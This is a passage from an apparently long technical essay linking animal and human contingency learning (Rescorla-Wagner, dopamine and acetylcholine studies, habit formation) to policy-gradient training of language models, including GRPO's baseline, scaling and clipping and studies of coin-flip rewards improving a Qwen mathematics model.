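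Biased sampling cannot produce the illusion by itself. If someone presses on 36 of 40 trials and the light comes on 75% of the time, they will see about 27 lights after a press and 3 without one. The rate is 0.75 in both cases (27/36 and 3/4). The estimate for trials without a press is unreliable because there are only four of them, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. For the illusion to occur, the person must also give too much weight to the 27 coincidences or not have finished learning.

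Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, incomplete learning would have this effect because the press gets some credit for outcomes until the background comes to predict them. If the outcome has the same probability with and without a press, the press's average weight at any point in learning is proportional to that probability. The table gives this average for a learner that starts with both weights at zero and has a step size of 0.1. The correct value is zero in every row.

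| Probability of outcome | Trials with a press | Weight after 40 trials | Weight after 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Frequent pressing makes the illusion larger and much slower to disappear, because the learner rarely sees what happens without a press. Biased sampling and incomplete learning are therefore parts of the same explanation as much as they are competing explanations.

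People may also calculate contingency correctly but mistakenly include the gaps between trials. Msetfi and colleagues (2005) found that the outcome-density effect in people who were not depressed depended on long gaps. Suppose someone presses on 20 of 40 trials and counts the gaps as 40 more occasions with no press and no light. If the light comes on in 75% of trials, whether or not the person presses, P(O|¬A) appears to be 15/60, or 0.25, and ΔP appears to be 0.5. If the light comes on in 25% of trials, ΔP appears to be only 0.17.

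None of these accounts explains why the healthy participants in the space-bar task gave an average rating of −15 when there were no rewards. A learner that starts from zero and never sees a reward has no reason to conclude that pressing prevents one. Frequent rewards may partly change how people use the rating scale. Allan, Siegel and Tangen (2005) reached a similar view in *A Signal Detection Analysis of Contingency Data*. They separated how well people distinguish strong contingencies from weak ones and how readily people report a contingency, and found that outcome density affected how readily people reported one.

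A wrong baseline would not give REINFORCE an outcome-density effect on average, because its score averages zero. The cruder rule that changes only after a press would show the effect. If its baseline starts at zero and catches up with the mean reward slowly, every early reward after a press counts for too much. For a program that keeps pressing at the same rate, the total excess is

α × p × q / β

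where α is the step size, p the probability of pressing, q the probability of reward and β the speed at which the baseline catches up. With α and β both at 0.1 and p at 0.5, the tendency to press ends up 0.375 too high when q is 0.75, and 0.125 too high when q is 0.25. Unlike the Rescorla-Wagner illusion, this error does not go away with more experience, because the rule has no way of correcting it once the baseline is accurate. But it would make people press more as free rewards became more frequent, and in the space-bar task they pressed less.

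### Competition from the surroundings

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, pressing falls because the box replaces the press as a predictor of food. If so, what a rat learns about the box without the lever should affect how well it later learns to press. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* describes a 1992 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues gave rats food some time after each press. The rats learned more slowly with longer delays, and did not learn at all with a 64-second delay unless they had first spent time in the box with neither lever nor food. That time had presumably made the box a poor predictor of food, so it competed less with the press.

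In *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Varga then added free food to these periods. During each session, food arrived 32 seconds after a lever press. Time in the box before the session, with the lever withdrawn, again helped the rats learn to press, but free food during that time reduced the benefit. The reduction was smaller when the free food was signalled, as expected if the signal replaced the box as the predictor of that food.

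These results are hard to explain by interruption, because the rats had no lever to press when the free food came. They are also hard to explain with a plain policy gradient. While the lever is missing, the program makes no choices about pressing that it could learn from, so free food could affect it only by raising its baseline, which would not change its average updates when the lever returned. However, the evidence comes from learning a new response with delayed food, and competition may matter less when an animal already presses reliably for immediate food.

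In people, competition can affect pressing without affecting judgement. In one experiment in *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, a conspicuous signal reduced pressing compared with no signal (p = 0.002) but made no detectable difference to causal ratings.

### Average reward as the cost of time

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2007) approached response rates through the cost of time in *Tonic Dopamine*. An animal that spends τ seconds on an action gives up what it could have earned in those seconds. If R̄ is its average reward per second, an action that brings a reward r is worth

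r − R̄τ

When every choice takes one second, R̄ is the same as the baseline V, and an action's value is on average its advantage. In Hammond's first experiment, a rat that presses in half the seconds has an R̄ of 0.025 before free water is added. Pressing is then worth 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025 and waiting is worth −0.025. After free water is added, R̄ is 0.05 and both actions are worth zero. This account therefore gives the same result as contingency about whether to press.

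It adds a prediction about speed. Suppose that acting quickly has a cost C/τ, which grows as τ shrinks. The total cost of haste and lost time, C/τ + R̄τ, is lowest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

With C at 0.2, the best time for an action is 2 seconds if the average reward rate R̄ is 0.05 and 1 second if R̄ is 0.2. Animals should therefore move faster when rewards are plentiful, because they lose more reward with each second they waste.

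Free rewards are an exception if they arrive at a steady rate whatever the animal does. They raise R̄, but they also arrive during the time the animal spends on an action, and the two effects cancel. An animal that noticed only the higher R̄ would speed up. In either case, the reward lost by taking longer gives no reason to slow down, so it cannot explain why people in the space-bar task pressed less as free rewards became more common. In Hammond's schedule the rats had another reason to slow down. Free water came only in seconds without a press, so each press gave up a chance of it.

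### Dopamine and acetylcholine

Much of the evidence on how the brain registers contingency comes from Pavlovian experiments, where the animal's actions don't affect the outcome. Scott describes the classic 1968 experiment, in which Rescorla gave rats tones and shocks. The rats' fear of the tone grew with the difference between the probability of shock during the tone and its probability at other times. Jenkins, Barnes and Barrera later argued that the rats could instead have been comparing the average wait for a shock during the tone with the average wait overall.

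More recent Pavlovian studies have measured dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, proposed that animals learn by looking back from each reward at what came before it. In this account, animals learn a retrospective contingency, which is the probability of the cue given a reward, compared with how often the cue occurs anyway. Prospective contingency measures how well the cue predicts the reward, as ΔP measures how well an action predicts an outcome.

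Unannounced free rewards reduce both the share of rewards that a cue precedes and the amount the cue adds to the reward an animal expects. An experimenter can separate these effects by announcing the free rewards with a second cue. Suppose the first cue precedes all 15 rewards in a session, and the experimenter adds 15 free ones. The first cue now precedes only half the rewards, whether or not the free ones are announced. If they are unannounced, the first cue also adds less to the expected reward, because the animal expects more reward when no cue is present. Announcing them prevents this, because an animal that has learned the second cue expects the free rewards only when that cue appears.

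In *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) compared the effects on mice of unannounced free rewards and free rewards announced by a second odour. Unannounced rewards reduced both the mice's licking after the first odour and their dopamine response to it, while announced rewards left both largely intact. This favours the prospective account and resembles the finding of Dickinson and colleagues that signalling free food lessened its damage to lever-press learning. A simple ΔP that counts every moment without the first odour as "no cue" would not predict this result, because announced rewards raise the comparison probability just as much as unannounced ones. The comparison has to leave out the moments when the second odour is present.

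Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead of cues in *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*. They recorded dopamine and another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, in the dorsomedial striatum, a deep brain region important for goal-directed action. Mice pressed a lever for food pellets. In the first three sessions, presses and pellets produced little response. By the 15th session, acetylcholine dipped about 0.6 seconds after a pellet arrived and then rebounded about a second later. When only half the presses produced a pellet, dopamine rose mainly after rewarded presses, but the acetylcholine dip was the same size whether or not food came.

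Chen and colleagues then delivered pellets at random, about every 80 seconds, and stopped rewarding presses. On the first day, acetylcholine still dipped and rebounded after a press. By the eighth day this response had disappeared and the mice pressed less, although the response to food remained. In other tests, disrupting the dip and rebound slowed learning and made the mice give up sooner when food stopped.

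Chen and colleagues conclude that the acetylcholine signal represents contingency. Their degradation procedure supports this less firmly than Hammond's would have, because presses stopped earning food when the free food began, and that change alone could have made the signal fade. Another of their tests suggests that timing matters too. When every press still earned a pellet but the pellet came five seconds later, the signal after the press shrank over six days and a signal after the pellet grew. The mice pressed as much as before, and food depended on pressing to the same degree throughout.

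## Group averages, scaling and clipping in language-model training

Companies that train language models by reward use policy gradients with the same parts as the lever task, but on a far larger scale. The prompt is the situation, and the action is a whole answer, which the model writes as a sequence of short pieces of text called tokens. On mathematics problems, a checking program usually gives a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

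Many of these companies turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and limits how far an update can move a token's probability, which is called clipping. For any single prompt, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keep the average update in the direction given by contingency, but clipping can change that direction. This may be one reason some models have improved at mathematics when their rewards were decided by a coin flip.

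### The group's mean as a baseline

Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, every prompt has its own baseline. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a shared baseline of 0.5 would strengthen nearly every answer to the easy problem and weaken nearly every answer to the hard one. These changes would cancel on average but add a lot of noise.

GRPO's mean includes the reward of the very answer it is judging, which breaks Williams's condition that the baseline must not depend on the action just taken. The damage is easy to calculate. If r̄ is the mean reward of a group of G answers, then for answer i

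r_i − r̄ = (1 − 1/G) × (r_i − mean reward of the other answers)

The mean reward of the other answers does not depend on answer i, so the right-hand side meets Williams's condition apart from the factor in front. For example, in a group of four with one success, r̄ is 0.25, so the success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Comparing each answer only with the other three would give 1 and −1/3, and multiplying these by 3/4 gives the same numbers. The factor shrinks the signal by half in groups of two and by about 6% in groups of 16, and a larger step size makes up for it.

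RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the mean reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out that this gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

### Dividing by the spread

GRPO next divides by s_r, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / s_r

Suppose a model can answer a problem either by writing a computer program (A) or by reasoning in words (¬A), and chooses A with probability π. As before, y is 1 for A and 0 for ¬A, and the score is y − π. Averaged over the group, the update is

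average of Â_i × (y_i − π) = Cov(y, r) / s_r = φ × s_y

where the covariance and the standard deviations are those of the group. Without the division, the update would be the covariance alone. With it, the update is φ, the correlation that Scott used to measure contingency in rats, times the standard deviation of the action. Like the correlation in Perez and Dickinson's model, this quantity ignores the size of the reward.

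It depends on how often reward occurs. The table varies the overall success rate for a policy with π = 0.5 and ΔP = 0.02.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 in which all rewards are equal | Average update, mean subtracted | Average update, also divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0.0047 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.0047 | 0.014 |
| 50% | less than 0.01% | 0.0047 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.0047 | 0.019 |

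The division makes the update about twice as large when success is very rare or nearly certain as when it is a coin flip. It cannot change the update's average direction. If K of the G answers succeed, each success gets a weight of √((G − K)/K) and each failure gets −√(K/(G − K)). The average update is then

√(K(G − K))/G × (mean score of successes − mean score of failures)

The number of successes affects only the multiplier, which is never negative. For any K, the difference in brackets has, on average, the same direction as the covariance of score and reward.

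This holds for one prompt at a time. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so giving some prompts larger updates can change the direction of the total update. Training without dividing by the standard deviation raises the model's average success rate. With the division and large groups, training instead raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, because the division scales each prompt's update by that function's slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)). An improvement from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

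### Groups that teach nothing

If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, each reward equals the mean and the update is zero. The group provides no evidence of contingency, because all the answers did equally well. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 produce no update, so most of the computing used on very hard problems has no effect.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so replacing them makes updates larger and steadier without changing their average direction. Dr. GRPO, also from 2025, stops dividing by the spread, which makes the update match the covariance again. It also stops dividing each answer's update by its length. In the original GRPO, that division makes the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000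 tokens than for one of 100.

When the first few answers to a prompt were all wrong, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. It kept only the correct ones and reused them in later updates. Discarding the wrong answers does not by itself bias the average, for the same reason that REINFORCE works without a baseline. The higher temperature can bias it, because the answers no longer come from the policy whose scores the program computes. On four tests of mathematics with images, the method averaged 55.1%, compared with 54.2% for GRPO and 49.5% before training.

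### A lone success

With 16 answers, a single success gets a weight of √15, or about 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If half the answers succeed, each success gets a weight of only 1. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when calculating the spread, which makes the largest weight 3.75. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) object in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lone success gets such a large weight even if the model guessed.

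A model that guesses every time on a question with four options will get about four answers out of 16 right. Guessing can also succeed on mathematics problems with free-form answers, but less often. In a standard set of about 7,400 such problems, Wang and colleagues classed 56% as having answers from a small enough range to guess. The answer is a whole number from −10 to 10 in 24% of the problems, and a random guess within that range succeeds about 5% of the time. Their figures imply that such guesses would succeed about 1.5% of the time over the full set.

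When a model guesses the right option by luck, the reward still depends on its choice, because another option would not have been rewarded. The reward did not depend on the text before the choice, but GRPO makes that text more likely as well.

Over many groups, the failures correct for this. Suppose a model reasons in 10% of its answers to a four-option question, always correctly, and guesses in the rest. It succeeds 32.5% of the time. Guesses make up 69% of the successes but all of the failures, so the average update still favours reasoning. The large weight on a lone success makes learning noisier, and training may end before the noise averages out. If the model's reasoning is right less than a quarter of the time, guessing earns more reward, and any policy gradient will train it to guess.

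Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative, SignBalance, that gives every success the same weight and scales the failures to balance them. They trained a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family with each method and tested it on eight sets of problems.

| Method | Four tests with free-form answers | Four tests with few possible answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 |
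| GRPO | 30.0 | 38.5 | 34.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 29.9 | 38.6 | 34.2 |
| DAPO | 29.7 | 42.8 | 36.3 |
| SignBalance | 30.1 | 43.1 | 36.6 |

SignBalance's gain appears in tests with few possible answers, as the theory predicts. But DAPO did nearly as well while keeping GRPO's weights, and Dr. GRPO did no better than GRPO, although it weights a lone success only about 1.9 times as heavily as a success in an evenly split group, compared with 3.87 times in GRPO. One of the tests has only 83 problems, of which SignBalance answered nine correctly and GRPO five. The evidence that overweighted guesses hold GRPO back is therefore weak.

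### Clipping

Writing answers is slow, so training programs usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the answers come from a policy that is slightly out of date. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the answer

The update follows the derivative of ρ, multiplied by Â. The derivative of ρ averages to zero over the old policy's choices, as the score does in REINFORCE.

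GRPO then clips the ratio ρ, usually at 0.8 and 1.2, a technique taken from the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A token stops contributing once ρ rises above 1.2 if Â is positive, or falls below 0.8 if Â is negative. This prevents a few updates from changing the policy too much, but it also removes some terms from the sum, so the remaining terms no longer add up to zero.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of clipping when rewards are random, so that positive and negative values of Â are equally likely for every token. While ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, their effects cancel on average. Above 1.2, only negative values contribute to the gradient, and they lower the token's probability. Below 0.8, only positive values contribute, and they raise it. Clipping therefore moves the policy back towards the one that generated the answers.

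The pull is uneven. Suppose the old policy wrote programs with probability 0.85 and reasoned in words with probability 0.15, and chance then moves θ, the log-odds of writing a program, up or down by the same amount.

| | Chance lowers θ | Chance raises θ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a program | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Ratio for a program | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| Ratio for words | 1.67 | 0.57 |
| Direction of the average push on θ | Up | Down |
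| Relative strength of the push | 2.4 | 1 |

In both cases the rarer option has left the permitted range, and the push is towards 0.85. The push is stronger from below 0.85 because a change in θ affects probabilities near the middle more than those near 1. Over many batches, a policy that changes at random should therefore drift towards the option it already chose most often. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more.

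The derivation assumes that the random rewards are independent of how far each probability has already moved. This assumption fails within a batch because earlier updates from the same rewards moved the probabilities, so a token with a positive Â is more likely than others to have a ratio above 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine the size of the drift in a real model.

### Coin-flip rewards

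If a coin flip decides each reward, every possible answer has a ΔP of zero. A learner that responds only to contingency should then not change on average, though its behavior can drift in a single run, as it did in the program with free food.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with coin-flip rewards, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

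The gain did not depend much on how often reward came. With reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, the model gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero produced no change, as it must when all rewards are equal. The division by spread helps explain the gain at 0.001. Only 1.6% of groups would contain a reward, or about one prompt in each batch of 64, but the rewarded answer would almost always get the full weight of 3.87.

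By contrast, the scores of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or fell with coin-flip rewards. Shao and colleagues also raised the Qwen model's score by 24.1 points by rewarding only particular wrong answers. This is a weaker test of contingency because those rewards depended on what the model wrote. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding a wrong answer close to the right one may reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

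An explanation has to cover both why the policy changed when no answer was rewarded more than another and why the change made it better at mathematics.

### Does clipping move the policy?

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They turned it off in the code, or changed one of two batch sizes so that each batch produced a single update and the ratio was always 1. None of the three gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. In the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism open. By the February 2026 revision, they gave clipping as the explanation.

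Their controls leave room for doubt. The runs with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so the models also had less opportunity to drift. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in the code and repeated the training with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a run's random choices), some runs still reached high scores.

Oertell and colleagues compared learning rules on the same Qwen model. With random rewards, its performance stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method related to the natural gradient. Under GRPO it rose with one seed and fell with another. In a separate task with two equally good actions and no language model, GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. RLOO and REINFORCE lack both clipping and division by spread, so these comparisons alone don't show which of the two causes the drift. However,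 random rewards divided by their spread still average zero for every answer, so the division should cause no drift on average, and clipping is the likely source.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model, training problems and main settings as Shao and colleagues. In their runs, performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the model could not have been learning from clipping.

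That calculation compares the typical sizes of the two parts, but with random rewards the larger part averages zero. The typical total of random steps grows with the square root of their number, while the total of steps in a constant direction grows with the number itself. If the correction always pointed the same way and were one-seventeenth as large as the random part, its total would match the random part's after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The true correction could be much smaller than this bound or could partly cancel out across updates, so the calculation does not show whether the correction matters.

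Chen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible answers, consistently fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Falling entropy fits a drift towards common answers. But scores improved in some runs where entropy fell and in some where it rose, so concentration on common answers cannot fully explain the improvement.

### Why a random push can raise the score

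Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen model's gain to a method it already used. Before training, in 65% of its answers, it wrote a Python program and then predicted the output, since it could not run code. These answers were right 61% of the time, and the others 28%. After training with random rewards, up to 96% of its answers contained code. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised the score from 49% to about 59%, roughly half the observed gain.

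A further test supports the explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model start every answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models they tested, so a drift towards common behaviour helps only if that behaviour works better than the alternatives.

The pigeons that Staddon and Simmelhag observed also converged on a typical response, but it replaced one that had been more frequent. The Qwen model instead moved further towards the response it already produced most often.

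*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that random rewards may have made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to recite answers from its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both scored zero on a set of problems released in 2025, after the Qwen model. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

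Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. This supports their explanation, though the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. The answers were often long decimals, so they had to replace the yes-or-no reward for correctness with partial credit. The model's better habits may also have been less useful for arithmetic.

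Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from how the model was prompted. The standard chat format, which wraps each problem in conversation markers, considerably lowered the untrained model's score, and much of the gain from training only brought the model back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar complaint about the starting scores in several such papers, including that of Shao and colleagues. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their critique replied that a better test might also raise the scores after training, and the critics agreed that all the models should ideally be re-evaluated in the same way.

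Memorised problems are not enough to produce the effect. Chen and colleagues saw no comparable gain in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that had probably seen the same problems. They did see one in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a stronger model built on Llama and trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as its updates grew out of control. With clipping, it also improved but did not collapse. However, they say that both the model's Llama base and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so this result does not show that the effect can occur without memorised problems.

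Their theory is that stronger models lose less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. If n of G answers are correct, they calculate an average loss of n(G − n)/G compared with accurate rewards. This loss is the same for 2 correct answers out of 16 as for 14, and it equals the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. Random rewards therefore provide no information about correctness on average, and the formula cannot explain an improvement.

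*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a study from January 2026, looked for the change inside a model and identified layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its tests count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study sets out to show, since a model could also start solving a problem for other reasons.

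*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against memorisation as a full explanation. The study used newly generated arithmetic word problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. One experiment compared a version from the end of general training with one from shortly after the start of the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. Both versions received identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

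| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Score before | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. The same number of wrong answers happened to be rewarded for both learners, so that number cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random-reward training can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use.

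In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the model cannot have learned anything about particular problems. It may have learned to answer in a more suitable form, and the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism could be that superficial.

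These averages do not prove that the updates were biased. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so even unbiased random drift could raise the mean score. The individual runs look consistent with such drift. When the later version learned from its own fresh answers, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the mean gain was 26.8 points. Across the 12 versions that Mao and colleagues tested from this stage, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, which were not used in training.

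The experiments therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from a steady push and how much from random drift in models that have more room to improve than to get worse. Test scores are a poor way to tell, because they depend on both how the policy changed and how useful the change was. A better measure would be how often the model writes code, averaged over many runs from the same starting point, with clipping on in half the runs and the same number of updates per batch in all of them. If clipping is responsible, code should become more common on average only in the clipped runs, including on problems where writing code makes the answers worse.

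## When the learner stops trying alternatives

A program that presses the lever in every bin can estimate how often food follows a press, but not how often food would have come without one. ΔP is the covariance of action and reward divided by the variance of the action. For this program both quantities are zero, so ΔP is undefined.

A program that presses in 99% of bins does only slightly better. Suppose food comes with probability 0.2 after a press and 0.6 otherwise. An estimate of ΔP from 1,000 bins then has a standard error of about 0.03 if the program presses half the time, but 0.16 if it presses 99% of the time, because only about ten bins lack a press. The program that presses 99% of the time would need about 30,000 bins to match the precision of the one that presses half the time.

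Successful learning leads to this problem because a policy gradient keeps strengthening the better action until the policy is saturated, meaning it takes that action almost every time. Well-trained animals also behave very regularly, and one theory holds that this regularity turns their actions into habits.

### A reversed contingency

Suppose a program has learned to press because food came with probability 0.6 after a press and 0.2 otherwise. The experimenter then swaps the two probabilities, so ΔP changes from 0.4 to −0.4. The average update to θ, before multiplying by the step size, is π(1 − π)ΔP. This is −0.1 for a program that presses half the time and about −0.004 for one that presses 99% of the time, so the program that almost always presses reacts about 25 times more slowly.

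The table shows how long a program with a step size of 0.1 would take to get back to pressing half the time if every update equalled its average. The last column gives this time for the natural gradient, which divides out the factor π(1 − π).

| Probability of pressing at the reversal | First average update | Bins to return to 0.5 | Bins with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.036 | 330 | 55 |
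| 0.99 | −0.0040 | 2,700 | 115 |
| 0.999 | −0.0004 | 25,000 | 170 |

With the ordinary gradient, undoing the training takes as long as the training did. The program takes 2,700 bins to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 when ΔP is 0.4, and another 2,700 to bring it back to 0.5 when ΔP is −0.4, because the updates at each probability are the same size in both directions. Dividing by the spread of rewards, as GRPO does, would not remove the delay, because the delay comes from the reduced spread of actions.

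The reversal also cuts the saturated program's average reward from about 0.6 to 0.2 pellets per bin. If its baseline is a running average that is still 0.6, most presses now earn less than the baseline, and each of those lowers θ a little. The program can therefore start pressing less before it has tried anything else. But it would also press less if food had become scarcer for every action. In that case, only the rare bins without a press, where the score is 99 times as large, would correct the mistake.

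### The natural gradient and the rare action

The natural gradient reduces the gap between the two preferences by an average of 0.04 per bin, no matter how saturated the policy is. But at π = 0.99, 99% of that average change comes from the 1% of bins without a press. When the learner updates from one action at a time, with V as the baseline, the preferences in a typical run barely change for about 100 bins and then make a very large jump.

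The direction of the jump depends on chance. V is now 0.204. When the program doesn't press, food arrives 60% of the time. If it arrives, the preference for not pressing rises by 0.1 × 0.796 / 0.01, or about 8, and the probability of pressing falls from 0.99 to 0.03 in a single step. If no food arrives, the same preference falls by about 2 and the probability of pressing rises to 0.999. It then takes about ten times as long, on average, before the program tries not pressing again.

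*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* avoids such jumps when rewards are noisy by making the step size depend on the action. For rewards between −1 and 1, the step size is

π(a) × |Q(a) − V| / 8

The first factor cancels the division by the action's probability. Working out the average change in the gap between the two preferences for the lever gives

π(1 − π) × ΔP × |ΔP| / 8

so the factor π(1 − π) is back. This version is certain to reach the best policy in the end, but after a reversal its first average update is again about 25 times smaller at π = 0.99 than at π = 0.5. A learner can react strongly to the few samples it has of a rare action or wait for more of them, and the natural gradient doesn't provide any extra samples.

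### Steady responding in Perez and Dickinson's model

In Perez and Dickinson's model, the strength of goal-directed control depends on the correlation between responses and rewards across samples in memory. Their simulated rat responds at most once a second, with probability p. The variance of its response count in a 20-second sample is therefore 20p(1 − p), and the factor p(1 − p) also appears in the policy gradient. As the rat approaches one response every second, the response counts in its samples become nearly identical.

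On a ratio schedule where each response has probability n of earning a reward, the correlation works out as

√(n(1 − p) / (1 − np))

The table gives its value when n is 0.1. The last column is the average update for a policy-gradient program that makes the same choice each second.

| Probability of responding each second | Correlation | Extra reward per response | Average policy-gradient update |
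|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Responding is just as useful in every row, but both learners get a weaker signal of this as their behavior becomes more regular. In the animal theory, a low correlation shifts control of the action from the goal-directed system to the habit system. Goal-directed strength falls, and habit strength grows because the habit system learns from whatever reward the two systems together fail to predict. The rat presses as much as before but no longer adjusts when the food loses its value. In a policy gradient, by contrast, low variance only slows learning. The update rule stays the same, and its average update still has the sign of ΔP.

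The two accounts would predict different behavior if an experimenter kept rewarding 60% of presses but also gave free food in every second without a press, making ΔP −0.4. A saturated policy-gradient program would slowly stop pressing. The free food would not affect the habit system, which changes only after a response and only according to whether that response earned a reward. The rat would stop only if its responding still varied enough for the remembered correlation to turn negative.

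Perez and Dickinson also predict that training with food that comes regardless of responding should make an action insensitive to devaluation. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

### Does overtraining produce habits?

Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained for longer on several ratio schedules stopped adjusting to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson list three later studies with similar results, but also some failures to replicate the effect. Jonkman and colleagues found in 2010 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats that earned sugar solution with every fifth press were still sensitive after 43 sessions.

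The timing of the test may explain some of the disagreement. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained three groups of rats on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds and found that they were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days, but not after 2 or 16. An experimenter who tested only on days 2 and 8 would have concluded that practice makes behaviour more goal-directed.

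The evidence from people is weaker. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. Two were attempts to replicate the 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, which found that people became insensitive to devaluation after long training on an interval schedule.

Perez and Dickinson argue that the mixed results are to be expected, because the schedule and the amount of practice matter only through their effect on whether the animal still experiences a correlation. One finding that fits this well comes from *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement* (DeRusso, Fan and colleagues, 2010). After the same long training, mice on random intervals ignored devaluation, while mice on fixed intervals, which speed up as each reward approaches, still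 responded to it. DeRusso and colleagues explained this differently, suggesting that when the time of reward is uncertain, actions and rewards are less close together in time, and that this produces habits.

Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained with two levers stayed goal-directed after 20 sessions, while rats trained with one lever did not. The result was the same when only one lever was present in the test, so the difference must have arisen in training, not because having a choice during the test made the two-lever rats think about the food.

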